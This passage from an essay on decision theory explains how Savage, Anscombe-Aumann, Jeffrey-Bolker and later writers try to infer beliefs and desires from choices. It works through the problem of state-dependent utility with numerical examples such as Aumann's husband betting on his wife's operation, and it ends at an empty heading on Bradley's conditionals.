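Savage defined "more likely" by a choice between bets. If someone prefers a bet that pays £10 if it rains to one that pays £10 if it is sunny, she thinks rain is more likely than sun. His fourth axiom guarantees that she would choose the same way for any other prize she wants.

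This gives only an order of likelihood, and the sixth axiom helps to turn it into numbers. Suppose we toss a coin ten times, which can produce 1,024 different sequences of heads and tails. If she doesn't care which sequence she bets on, she treats them all as equally likely, so she must give each a probability of 1/1,024. Nobody has to tell her that the coin is fair. We then offer her a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if the tosses produce one of the first 716 sequences on a list. If she prefers to bet on rain, but switches to the coin when we add one more sequence to the list, her probability for rain is between 716/1,024 and 717/1,024, or roughly 0.7. More tosses would narrow the range.

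Savage's proof uses the axioms, without a coin, to divide the states into more and more events that are almost equally likely, meaning that the person betting would never prefer a bet on one group of them to a bet on a group with one more event. This requires infinitely many states, so the umbrella man, who considers only rain and sun, would have to consider coin tosses too.

Once we know her probabilities, we can find her utilities as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, with her own probabilities in place of known odds. For acts with finitely many outcomes, Savage's theorem says that she prefers act *f* to act *g* exactly when

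Σ P(s) × u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) × u(g(s))

where the sums are over the states, or over events within which neither act's outcome changes. Only one probability function fits her preferences in this form, and the utility function is unique except for its zero and unit.

### A shorter proof with a roulette wheel

In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the proof by bringing back known odds. They combined two kinds of gamble: a horse race, where people may disagree about the chances, and a roulette wheel, where everyone accepts them. In their framework, an act specifies which lottery ticket a person receives for each possible winner of the race, and the wheel then settles the lottery.

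We can measure utility directly with the wheel, using von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. To find how strongly someone believes that a horse will win, we offer her a choice between £10 if it wins and a chance of £10 on the wheel, and vary that chance until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at 0.7, her probability for the horse is 0.7. Savage had to find fine gradations of probability among the states, but here the wheel provides them all, so two horses are enough. We do have to assume that she believes the odds we give her for the wheel.

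The framework also makes it easier to see how the theorem separates belief from desire. If her preferences are linear in the known odds, we can score an act by adding up a number for each state. If she also ranks lotteries the same way whichever horse wins, each of those numbers comes from the same utility function, multiplied by a weight for that state. Anscombe and Aumann scaled the weights to add up to 1 and treated them as her probabilities.

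A state could have a large weight because the agent thinks it likely, or because prizes matter more to her in that state. Anscombe and Aumann, like Savage, attribute the whole weight to belief. Suppose the umbrella man and his rival both have a weight of 0.7 on rain, but the rival thinks the probability of rain is only 0.4. He cares more than the umbrella man about what happens in the rain, and less about what happens in the sun. The rival satisfies all the axioms, yet the theorem wrongly gives his probability of rain as 0.7.

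### A prize worth the same in every state

Separating belief from desire therefore depends on assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. Savage's third and fourth axioms express part of this assumption. The third requires a person to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and the fourth requires her attitude to risk to stay the same across states.

An example adapted from Baccelli shows what the fourth axiom rules out. A farmer thinks a good harvest and a bad one are equally likely. After a good harvest, £x would be worth x to him, but after a bad one he would be more cautious with money, and £x would be worth √x. He can bet either on a bad harvest or on an event that has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if the harvest is good.

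| Prize | Bet on the unlikely event | Bet on a bad harvest |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| £9 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

He bets on the unlikely event when £100 is at stake, and on a bad harvest when £9 is at stake. Inferring his beliefs from these bets would give opposite answers about which event he thinks more likely, although his beliefs are definite and never change. Becoming more careful after a bad harvest isn't irrational. Baccelli concludes that the fourth axiom is a condition for the measurement to work, not a requirement of rationality. On his account, Savage improved on de Finetti by allowing any attitude to risk, as long as it is the same in every state.

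The farmer's choices at least show that something is wrong. No choices among bets like these could violate the rest of the assumption, which is that prizes matter equally in every state. This part is not one of the seven axioms. Savage builds it in by giving each outcome the same utility in every state.

### Omelets from rotten eggs

To measure the utility of an outcome on its own, Savage also needed *constant acts*, which yield the same outcome in every state. When he says that someone prefers one outcome to another, he means that she prefers the constant act that yields the first to the constant act that yields the second. His proof requires a constant act for every outcome, though he never lists this among his axioms.

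Many of these acts are impossible. A constant act for "six-egg omelet" would have to produce a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) gives the example of someone who goes to the airport and finds that her flight has been cancelled. A constant act would have her arrive by plane anyway, or at least give her something of exactly the same value.

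We might try to avoid the problem by choosing outcomes that can occur in any state, but their value may then depend on the state. Savage considered a woman who is going on a picnic and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but doesn't know whether there will be somewhere to swim. She could own a bathing suit in either state, but Savage did not count owning one as an outcome, because its value depends on where the picnic is. He wanted outcomes like "a refreshing swim with friends", which may be equally welcome in any state but can't occur without water. In general, the more we put into the description of an outcome to keep its value constant, the fewer states it can occur in.

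Money can be paid in any state, so we could replace each outcome with a sum of money that the person values equally. Gaifman and Liu object that this gives up the main attraction of Savage's system, its ability to evaluate things other than money and goods. The same sum may also be worth more to the person in some states than in others, as it was for the farmer.

Gaifman and Liu accept that decision theorists have always asked about imaginary choices, but they distinguish ordinary hypothetical situations from physical impossibilities. John can imagine a miracle that turns a rotten egg into part of a good omelet, but Savage's proof also requires him to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside things that could really happen. The problem is worse if preferences are supposed to be choices. Blume and Easley quote Savage's explanation that preferring one act to another means, loosely speaking,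 that the person would choose it if these were the only two available. Nobody can offer John the miraculous omelet, so no actual choice could reveal how he ranks it.

### Managing with two constant acts

Gaifman and Liu proved in 2018 that two constant acts are enough, as long as the person prefers one to the other and we consider only acts with finitely many outcomes. In John's case, he could go without breakfast in both, and receive £20 in one and nothing in the other. Both outcomes are possible whether the egg is good or rotten. We give the first a utility of 1 and the second a utility of 0, and measure all his probabilities using bets with these outcomes as prizes.

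Suppose this shows that John gives the egg a 0.8 chance of being good. To find the utility of a six-egg omelet, we offer it to him only if the egg is good, with no breakfast and no money if it is rotten. We compare this with an act that gives him £20 if the egg is good and some further event also happens, and nothing otherwise. By changing the further event, we look for the point at which he is indifferent. If he is indifferent when the probability of winning the £20 is 0.6, then

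0.8 × u(six-egg omelet) = 0.6 × 1

and the omelet has a utility of 0.75. We never had to ask him about an omelet made with a rotten egg.

The restriction to finitely many outcomes matters little in practice. Savage resisted a similar restriction because he thought the same reasoning would make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that his system is meant to explain what personal probability is, and for that it need only cover choices between finitely many options with finitely many outcomes. They also removed another assumption that Savage had found awkward, that any infinite sequence of events can be combined into a single event. Their proof still needs infinitely many events, but a much smaller collection of them is enough.

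The result removes most of the impossible acts, but the probabilities we infer for John depend entirely on the two remaining prizes. He must care as much about getting £20 rather than nothing when the egg is good as when it is rotten. Otherwise, we would mistake a difference in desire for a difference in belief.

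## Why do the same bets fit different beliefs and desires?

The umbrella man and his rival disagree about the weather but would make all the same bets. For anyone who maximises expected utility, we can invent countless rivals who have different beliefs but would make the same bets. The rivals' desires differ too, so we could rule them out if we already knew how much the person cares about prizes in each state. Savage's method assumes that this doesn't vary from state to state. If it does, the person has *state-dependent utility*.

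### How to construct a rival

Suppose a prize *x* has a utility of u(x, s) to a woman if she receives it in state *s*. She then values an act *f* at Σ P(s) × u(f(s), s). To construct a rival, we pick any positive number k(s) for each state, multiply the state's probability by it, and divide every utility in that state by it. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, so we also divide each of them by their total, *K*. The rival values the same act at

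Σ [k(s) × P(s) / K] × [u(f(s), s) / k(s)] = (1/K) × Σ P(s) × u(f(s), s)

Each k(s) cancels, so the rival's value for any act is the woman's value divided by *K*. Both therefore rank all acts in the same order.

For example, suppose the woman thinks two states are equally likely, and £x is worth x to her in either one. We choose 1.6 for the first state and 0.4 for the second, so *K* is 1.

| | First state | Second state |
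|---|---|---|
| **The woman** | | |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utility of £x | x | x |
| Probability × utility | 0.5x | 0.5x |
| **Her rival** | | |
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility of £x | 0.625x | 2.5x |
| Probability × utility | 0.5x | 0.5x |

A bet that wins £30 in the first state and loses £20 in the second is worth 15 − 10 = 5 to both of them. They agree on the product of probability and utility in each state, and an act's value depends only on these products.

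We could have given the rival any other probabilities, as long as neither was 0. Baccelli concludes that the only thing we can firmly infer from a person's bets about her probability for a state is that it is above 0 if she cares which prize she gets in that state.

We can also add a constant to every utility in a state, and the constant can differ between states. Karni and Schmeidler (1980) state in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* that two sets of products of probability and utility fit the same preferences between acts exactly when we can turn one into the other by multiplying every product by the same positive number and then adding a constant for each state.

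Suppose we add 1,000 to the utility of everything that could happen to the woman in the second state. She gives this state a probability of 0.5, so the value of every act rises by 500, including the act of not betting at all. Her choices stay the same, although she would now be far happier if the second state occurred. Bets can therefore show only how much a person cares about the prizes once a state has occurred, not how much she cares which state occurs.

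### A husband's bets on an operation

Robert Aumann, who co-wrote the roulette-wheel proof, gave the best-known example in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987). Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Baccelli, retelling the example, supposes that Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure. Mrs Smith wants his expert opinion before deciding whether to have the operation, and she asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets.

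The theorist's inference depends on how much Mr Smith would value money if his wife died. Baccelli considers several possibilities, always assuming that £x would be worth x to him if she lived.

| If she died, £x would be worth | His probability that she will die | What Savage's method gives |
|---|---|---|
| x/2, because he would enjoy everything less | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| the same whatever x is, because nothing would matter to him | 1/2 | 0 |
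| −x, because he would give up worldly things | 1/3 | no probability |

In the first case, the products for a pound are 0.5 if she lives and 0.25 if she dies. A theorist using Savage's method would attribute the whole difference to belief and tell Mrs Smith that her husband gives her a 2/3 chance of surviving. She might agree to the operation for that reason, although he thinks her chances are even.

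In the second case, Mr Smith wouldn't pay a penny for a bet that wins only if his wife dies. Someone certain that she would live wouldn't either. Decision theorists call an event *null* for a person if she doesn't care what she gets when it happens. Baccelli points out that an event can be null because the person thinks it is impossible or because nothing would matter to her if it happened. Savage's theorem assigns a probability of 0 to both kinds.

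In the third case, Mr Smith would rather bet on something impossible, which is worth 0 to him, than win £1 if his wife dies, which is worth −1/3. If the theorist took this preference as evidence of belief, they would conclude that he thinks her death is less likely than an impossible event. But these preferences violate Savage's third axiom, so the theorist would at least have a warning. In the first two cases, Mr Smith satisfies all seven axioms, and nothing in his bets would suggest a mistake.

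The bets also can't show how much Mr Smith wants his wife to live. Suppose another husband doesn't care whether his wife survives, but has the same opinion of the operation and would value money just as Mr Smith would in either case. He would place the same bets as Mr Smith.

Savage replied that we should describe the prizes more fully. "£50, and the operation has failed" is a different outcome from "£50, and the operation has succeeded", so Mr Smith can value them differently without having state-dependent utility. Baccelli objects that Savage's method would then require Mr Smith to rank an act that gives him £50 and a successful operation even if the operation fails. This is the same problem as the good omelet made with a rotten egg. Describing every prize this way would also rule out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists use it to represent the ordinary idea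 that money may matter more or less to people when they are ill.

Savage told Aumann that the problem was serious, but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas, 2023, *Belief identification by proxy*).

### Why Savage's probability is unique only by convention

In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used an example with two currencies to show how much Savage's single probability function depends on assuming that prizes have the same utility in every state. The exchange rate in the example varies with the state (Baccelli 2019, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*).

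For instance, suppose £1 is worth €1 in the first state and €2 in the second. A woman is indifferent between £10 in the first state and £10 in the second, and the same goes for any other sum in pounds. An observer who assumes that a pound is worth the same to her in both states will conclude that she thinks them equally likely. But €10 is worth £10 in the first state and only £5 in the second, so she needs €20 in the second state to match €10 in the first. An observer who assumes that a euro is worth the same to her in both states will conclude that she thinks the first state is twice as likely as the second (2/3 against 1/3). Both observers have recorded her preferences correctly, and both find that she satisfies Savage's axioms. They can't both be right about her beliefs, but none of her bets would show which of them is right, if either is.

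Measuring the bets in goods instead of currency still requires an assumption about what she wants. Suppose she is indifferent between getting ten loaves if the first state occurs and getting ten if the second does. To infer that she thinks the states equally likely, we would have to assume that a loaf is worth the same to her in both, but she may be hungrier in one than in the other.

Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, calls the assumption of constant utility a convention that no choice between Savage's acts could test. Savage's probability is therefore unique only given that convention, just as Bangkok's utility of 3/4 was unique only once we had chosen a scale. No scale for the cities was more correct than another, but Mr Smith has an opinion about the operation, and the convention can lead us to assign him the wrong probability.

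Tsakas suggests that people overlook the problem because they confuse state-independent preferences, which Savage's axioms require, with state-independent utility. If Mr Smith would enjoy everything half as much after his wife's death, his bets would still fit a state-independent utility function, even though his actual utility depends on whether she is alive.

Baccelli argues that Ramsey's method has the same gap if we use only choices. The traveller who didn't mind swapping Cardiff and Amsterdam between heads and tails might give heads a probability of 1/3 and care twice as much about which city she visits if the coin lands heads. Ramsey's requirement that she be neutral about the coin is meant to exclude this, but it is an assumption about her desires. I would assume that someone is neutral about a coin toss, but not about the outcome of his wife's operation.

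Karni shows that watching how people respond to news doesn't by itself separate their beliefs from their desires. Suppose the woman and her rival from the first table receive news that is twice as likely in the first state as in the second. Her probabilities change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 2/3 and 1/3, and the rival's change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 8/9 and 1/9. When we multiply probability by utility, a pound in the first state is now worth twice as much to each of them as a pound in the second, so they still agree on every bet.

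### When the wrong probability will do

We can predict someone's bets without knowing which rival she is. We can use the products without separating them, or choose probabilities that make the predictions convenient. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, take the second approach to preserve a result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had shown that someone who dislikes risk will put at least a little money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. With state-dependent utility, this claim has no definite meaning, because we could calculate the expected return with any rival's probabilities. Karni and Schmeidler choose the probabilities that go with utilities that make a first extra pound worth the same in every state, and prove that Arrow's result then holds.

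Take the Mr Smith who thinks his wife is equally likely to live or die and would enjoy money half as much without her. We offer him an investment that gains £3 if she lives and loses £5 if she dies. He expects to lose £1 on average, but he still wants it because its expected utility is positive (0.5 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 0.25). Karni and Schmeidler's definition gives a probability of 2/3 that she lives and 1/3 that she dies. With these probabilities the investment has an expected gain of about 33p, so we would correctly predict that he will invest.

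They don't claim that these probabilities are his beliefs. For many people, the probabilities would also change with wealth, and there is no reason for a person's opinion of an operation to change that way. Mrs Smith needs the 1/2, though an investment adviser might prefer the 2/3.

If we attribute the wrong beliefs to someone, we can also mispredict what they will do in a new situation. Karni describes an employer who knows exactly how a worker ranks bets and how the worker will revise his probabilities after news. But the employer is wrong about the worker's initial probabilities, and so designs a contract that fails to give the worker the intended incentives.

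### Imagining different odds

Karni and Schmeidler had earlier proposed a way to identify beliefs themselves. We ask the person to rank imaginary lotteries that specify how likely each state is, as well as what she gets in it. She doesn't need her own beliefs to rank them, so we can learn about her desires from her rankings. We can then work out her beliefs from her real bets.

For example, we could ask Mr Smith to imagine that his wife's chance of surviving is exactly 50%, and to choose between £100 if she lives and a larger sum if she dies. If he is indifferent when the larger sum is £200, a pound would be worth half as much to him after her death. We then offer him the same choice for real, without telling him what to believe. If £200 is again the point of indifference, he really does think her chances are even. If it takes £800, then

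P(she lives) × 100 = P(she dies) × ½ × 800

and he gives her a 0.8 chance of surviving.

This example requires Mr Smith to imagine only one set of odds, but Karni and Schmeidler's method also requires comparisons between different odds. Their example is a football fan who can watch a match in the stadium or on television. Before hearing the weather forecast, he can easily say which he would choose if it gave a 15% chance of rain. It is harder for him to say whether he would prefer being in the stadium when it is raining to being at home when it is sunny. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is difficult to think of a real situation in which he would face that choice, though they think he could make the comparison. If Mr Smith could make such comparisons, his answers would also show how much he wants his wife to live, since he could compare her survival with her death plus a large sum of money.

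The drawback is that we no longer rely on choice. Baccelli points out that people always choose with the beliefs they have at the time, so nobody chooses between acting on one set of beliefs and acting on another. Even in the easier case, Mr Smith has to put aside his medical opinion and reason as if the chance were 50%, and we can't check that he has done so. The method also can't fully help in the case where nothing would matter to Mr Smith after his wife's death. It would show that this is why he ignores bets on her death, but not how likely he thinks she is to die.

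Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) run into the same difficulty in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, which studies medical and legal decisions by people who care about what would have happened if they had decided differently. For example, a doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with an experimental drug than to let one die whom the drug would have saved. If we know only how the doctor ranks treatment policies for a single population, many combinations of utilities and beliefs about that population will fit her ranking. Koch and colleagues get a unique utility function, apart from its scale, by asking her to rank policies across different populations as well. They suggest that officials face such choices when they can afford to run a programme in only one of two cities. This seems to me only partly comparable, because the officials choose where to run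 the programme, and both populations will exist whatever they decide.

### Betting on the treatment instead of the recovery

Tsakas uses only real bets. In his example, Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness, has left a woman's husband paralysed, and we want to know how likely she thinks he is to recover. We can't infer this from her bets on his recovery, because extra money may be worth more to her if he recovers and they can spend it together.

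Tsakas's solution is to have her bet on something else connected to his recovery. Suppose her husband is in a trial where he has an even chance of getting a new drug or a placebo, and nobody tells her which he got. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she won't care which it was.

We offer her a choice between £100 if he recovers and had the drug, and £100 if he recovers and a roulette wheel stops on a winning number. Both bets pay only if he recovers, so it doesn't matter how much money would be worth to her in that case. If she is indifferent when the wheel gives a 2/3 chance of winning, she thinks that if he recovers, there is a 2/3 chance that he had the drug. Suppose similar bets that pay only if he stays paralysed give a probability of 1/4. She knows that his overall chance of getting the drug was ½, so her probability *r* that he will recover must satisfy

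(2/3) × r + (1/4) × (1 − r) = 1/2

which gives *r* = 0.6. We can also work out what she would have thought without the trial. She gives a probability of 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 to his recovering after taking the placebo, and his chance of getting the placebo was 0.5. So she thinks that a placebo patient like him has a 0.4 chance of recovery.

The method works only if she thinks the drug makes a difference. If she thought it was useless, both probabilities from her bets would be ½, and any value of *r* would fit. Tsakas also assumes the drug has no side effects she would care about, and that the husband doesn't know he is in a trial, so the placebo can't affect him psychologically.

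All the evidence here comes from choices, but we still need an assumption about desire to interpret it. A woman who valued money more when her husband had recovered thanks to the drug could make the same bets with different beliefs. Tsakas compares his method to economists' use of *instrumental variables*, where researchers replace an assumption that is hard to defend with one that is easier to defend. I think the comparison is fair, because it is much easier to believe that a woman doesn't care which pill her husband took than that she doesn't care whether he can walk.

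### Watching how often choices change

In *Bayesian Identification*, Lu (2019) also relies on choices, but looks at how often people make each one with different amounts of information. He proves that we can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities by comparing two situations, as long as people are strictly better informed in one than in the other. If we know how the information relates to the states, one situation is enough. His suggested applications include detecting bias in hiring, loan approvals and medical advice.

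This is compatible with Karni's result that a person and her rival respond to news in the same way, because they would still disagree about how often to expect each piece of news, which can help us tell them apart. Suppose a loan officer is reluctant to lend. She may think only half of her applicants will repay, and care about money equally whether they repay or default. Or she may think 80% will repay, but care four times as much about money when they default. These explanations match the two people in the first table, so her decisions fit both.

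We now give her credit reports, half of which are good. Suppose her decisions imply a repayment probability of 0.8 after a good report and 0.2 after a bad one under the first explanation, and about 0.94 and 0.5 under the second. Her probability before reading a report should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have afterwards. The first explanation passes this test because 0.8 and 0.2 average 0.5, her starting probability, but the second fails because 0.94 and 0.5 average only 0.72, when her starting probability under that explanation is 0.8.

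This inference depends on the officer expecting good reports about as often as they occur. If she thought that 80% of applicants would repay, she would expect 68% of the reports to be good. But she might be wrong about her applicants, and then we would mistake an optimist who hates defaults for someone who thinks half of them will repay. So the example needs an assumption about how accurate her beliefs are, whereas Tsakas needed one about what the wife cares about. Tsakas considers Lu's method very promising but notes that it may need a lot of data, since we have to see the same kind of choice many times.

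Robert Nau was more pessimistic, arguing in 2001 that we can learn a person's true probabilities only from what she tells us. Other decision theorists have concluded that choices reveal a person's beliefs only about events she can influence. Baccelli rejects this in his 2019 paper, arguing that under certain assumptions choices can also identify the beliefs of people who have no such influence, provided they don't maximise expected utility. Different pairs of beliefs and desires fit the same bets because a change in the beliefs can cancel a change in the desires, and this cancelling depends on the expected utility formula. If someone combines beliefs and desires in another way, as people who choose as Allais described seem to, fewer pairs may fit her choices.

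## What if belief and desire have the same objects?

Savage gave probabilities to states and utilities to outcomes. Whether it will be sunny is a state, so his framework can record how strongly a woman planning a picnic expects sun, but not how much she wants it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that an observer using Savage's theory would therefore miss her desire for sun. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, argues that even the value of an outcome depends on belief. One of Savage's outcomes was a refreshing swim with friends. A swimmer may get cramp and drown, so how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks that is.

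In Richard Jeffrey's theory, first published in 1965, people believe and desire the same kind of thing, *propositions*, such as that it will be sunny tomorrow. Each proposition has a probability and a *desirability*, which measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. Philosophers disagree about whether people should choose acts by this measure, but here we use it only to describe what someone wants.

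### Desirability as an average

Suppose a proposition A can be true in two ways, A₁ and A₂, which exclude each other. Jeffrey's formula for its desirability V is

V(A) = P(A₁ | A) × V(A₁) + P(A₂ | A) × V(A₂)

where P(A₁ | A) is the probability of A₁ given that A is true. For example, suppose a swim without cramp has a desirability of 5 and a swim with cramp has −10. If the swimmer thinks she has a 0.1 chance of getting cramp, the swim has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−10) = 3.5. If she thought the chance was 0.4, it would fall to −1.

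We can set the zero of the scale at a *tautology*, a proposition that must be true, such as that tomorrow will either be sunny or not. Learning a tautology tells the picnicker nothing, so good news has a positive desirability and bad news a negative one. Suppose she thinks tomorrow will be sunny, rainy or cloudy, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and that their desirabilities are 2, −1 and −2/3. The tautology's desirability is the average of these, weighted by probability, which is 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−2/3) = 0. If she learned only that it would not be cloudy, that news would have a desirability of (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.7, or about 0.29.

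In Jeffrey's theory, when we combine sun and rain into "sunny or rainy", they keep the relative probabilities the agent already gives them. She never has to rank impossible acts, such as making a good omelet with a rotten egg, as she would in Savage's theory. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that it lets people keep their actual beliefs about what causes what.

### What Bolker proved

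The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory in 1966. The theorem requires a person to rank a very large collection of propositions. If the collection contains two propositions, it also contains their negations and the proposition that at least one of them is true. It leaves out contradictions, and it has no smallest elements, so we can always divide a proposition into more specific ones. For example, we can divide "sunny" into "sunny and windy" and "sunny and still", and then divide each of those again. No proposition is specific enough for its value to be independent of her beliefs, as the values of Savage's outcomes were supposed to be.

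Nobody has ranked a collection like this. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, citing the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, point out that it contains more propositions than any language has sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey thought rationality requires only that we could extend a person's preferences to a complete ranking without incoherence.

Bolker's theorem has two axioms besides completeness, transitivity and a continuity condition. *Averaging* requires that if the picnicker prefers A to B, and A and B exclude each other, then she ranks "A or B" between them. She prefers sun to rain, so she must like "sunny or rainy" less than "sunny" and more than "rainy". Broome notes that averaging is much weaker than the independence axiom of other theories, which also covers mixtures of prospects at any odds we choose.

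The other axiom, *impartiality*, concerns a test for whether two propositions are equally likely. Suppose cloud with a north wind and cloud with a south wind are equally unwelcome to the picnicker, and she thinks the first has a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.1. She would rather learn "sunny, or cloudy with a south wind" than "sunny, or cloudy with a north wind". The desirability of the former is about 1.33 and that of the latter about 0.93, because cloud with a south wind is less likely and so lowers the desirability less. She would be indifferent only if the two kinds of cloudy weather were equally likely. The axiom requires the test to give the same result whatever we use in place of "sunny", as long as it excludes both and isn't exactly as welcome as they are. Broome admits that this is hard to justify without assuming the formula we are trying to derive, but thinks Savage's fourth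 axiom has the same weakness.

If her preferences satisfy these conditions, there is a probability function and a desirability function that obey Jeffrey's formula and rank every proposition as she does. But there are usually many such pairs, and they differ in more than the zero and unit of the desirability scale.

### A picnicker who expects sun

To construct a rival, we choose a number *c* and replace the picnicker's probabilities and desirabilities with

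P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + cV(X))

V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + cV(X))

The number *c* must keep 1 + cV(X) positive for every proposition X. The product of probability and desirability stays the same because this factor cancels. The new probabilities still add up to 1, because the changes add up to *c* times the desirability of the tautology, which is 0. Jeffrey's formula still holds too. It only requires that, when two propositions exclude each other, their probabilities add up to the probability of "one or the other", and their products of probability and desirability add up in the same way. Both conditions remain true after the change.

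The ranking stays the same too. If x is greater than y, then x + cxy is greater than y + cxy, so x(1 + cy) is greater than y(1 + cx). Dividing both sides by (1 + cx)(1 + cy), which is positive, gives x / (1 + cx) greater than y / (1 + cy).

The table shows what happens to the picnicker's numbers when *c* is 0.3.

| | Sunny | Rainy | Cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The picnicker** | | | |
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
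| Desirability | 2 | −1 | −2/3 |
| **Her rival** | | | |
| 1 + cV | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Probability | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Desirability | 1.25 | −1.43 | −0.83 |
| **Product for both** | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The picnicker thinks rain is more likely than sun, and her rival thinks the opposite. Both would most like to hear that it will be sunny, then cloudy, then rainy. They also rank every combination the same way, even though a combination such as "sunny or rainy" has a desirability of 0.29 for the picnicker and 0.26 for the rival. The rival is more optimistic, but sun would please her less and rain would upset her more.

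Changing the zero or the unit of the scale can't account for the difference. Cloud is one ninth of the way from rain to sun on the picnicker's scale and two ninths on her rival's. In Savage's theory, everyone who fitted the same preferences would agree on that fraction.

The three kinds of weather belong to a larger collection of propositions. If she ranked only these and their combinations, there would be just seven propositions, and many other numbers would fit her ranking. Because Bolker's collection has no smallest elements, it provides enough comparisons to exclude every alternative except those we get by choosing *c* or changing the scale. The larger collection also limits *c*. We can use 0.3 only if every proposition, however specific, has a desirability above −10/3. If nothing were better than 2 or worse than −1, *c* could be anything between −0.5 and 1, and the probability of sun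 could be anything between 0 and 0.9.

Her preferences do settle some questions about her beliefs. If she doesn't care how a coin lands, heads has a desirability of 0, so its probability is the same for every rival. If two propositions are equally welcome, we multiply both probabilities by the same number, so their order can't change. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, who use Bolker's result to argue that choices can't fix a person's state of mind, seem to overlook this. They imagine someone considering two possibilities, that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. They claim that her preferences can't settle which she thinks is more likely, but they can if she doesn't care where it snows, because the two possibilities are then equally welcome.

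### Desires without limit

If desirability has no upper or lower limit, *c* must be 0, so the probabilities are unique. The factor 1 + cV(X) must be positive, but any positive *c* makes it zero or negative for sufficiently bad news. This happens at a desirability of −10/3 when *c* is 0.3, and at −1,000 when *c* is 0.001. Sufficiently good news rules out negative values of *c* in the same way.

The freedom returns if desirability is limited on even one side. If it has no upper limit but never falls as low as −10/3, we can still set *c* at 0.3, and then every new desirability is below 10/3. Broome concludes that having no limit on one side need not mean that anything is extremely desirable. Even if she can always think of something better and something worse, her desirabilities may not be unlimited, since they might rise through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 without ever reaching 2. Jeffrey gave an exact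 condition on preferences for desirability to be unlimited in both directions, but Broome finds it hard to grasp intuitively.

Most philosophers doubt that people have such desires, or should have them. One reason is the St Petersburg paradox. Suppose we toss a coin until it lands heads, and give someone a prize worth 2 if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so the game has infinite expected utility, and she should give up any ordinary good to play it. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, considers this a compelling reason not to have unlimited desires. Broome replies that Jeffrey's theory doesn't let us attach prizes to odds of our choosing, so the paradox doesn't rule out unlimited desires within that theory. But this gives us no reason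 to attribute them to the picnicker. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object, it is also hard to believe that someone needs unlimited desires to have definite beliefs.

### Joyce's ranking of beliefs

Joyce rejects the suggestion that the picnicker has no opinion about whether sun is more likely than rain beyond what her preferences settle. He argues that someone with moderate desires would then be unable to compare the chances of very good and very bad things, but could compare them if her desires were stronger. He also writes that a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely.

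Joyce therefore adds a second ranking to Jeffrey's theory, which orders propositions by how confident a person is in them. This ranking has to satisfy its own axioms. For instance, if she thinks X more likely than Y, and Z excludes both, she must think "X or Z" more likely than "Y or Z". Joyce shows that preferences alone can't guarantee even this much consistency. A person with limited desires could satisfy all of Bolker's axioms and still be more confident in X than in Y, and also more confident in "not X" than in "not Y". He then proves that if both rankings satisfy their axioms and fit together, only one probability function represents them, and desirability is unique except for its zero and unit.

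If the picnicker is more confident of rain than of sun, then 0.4 × (1 − c) is greater than 0.3 × (1 + 2c), so *c* is below 0.1 and we can exclude the rival. A single exact comparison would settle the rest. Suppose an observer has mistakenly given her the rival's numbers, and then finds that she is exactly as confident of sun as of an event with a probability of 0.3 that she doesn't care about. The observer can work out the correction:

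c = (0.3 − 0.48) / (0.48 × 1.25) = −0.3

Using this value of *c* on the rival's numbers gives the picnicker's own probabilities and desirabilities for every proposition.

To learn from a bet which weather someone thinks more likely, we have to assume that the prize matters equally to them in both kinds of weather, as Savage did. Suppose a small prize would add 0.1 to the picnicker's desirability in any weather, but would add about 0.04 to her rival's if it was sunny and about 0.20 if it rained. Given the choice, both would bet on rain, although the rival thinks sun more likely.

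We would need that assumption for only one event, since one exact probability is enough. But it has to be an event the person cares about, because every rival gives the same probability to the events she doesn't care about. The events she cares about are also the ones that may change what a prize is worth to her. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) gives the extreme example that no act could make someone indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity.

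Hattiangadi and Stefánsson conclude that choices can't supply the second ranking. We could ask the picnicker what she expects, but then we would be relying on her answer as well as her choices. This would not trouble Joyce, who thinks it was a mistake to try to derive belief from preference. His theorem shows that beliefs and desires can both be definite in Jeffrey's theory, but not how an observer could discover them.

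### Bradley's conditionals

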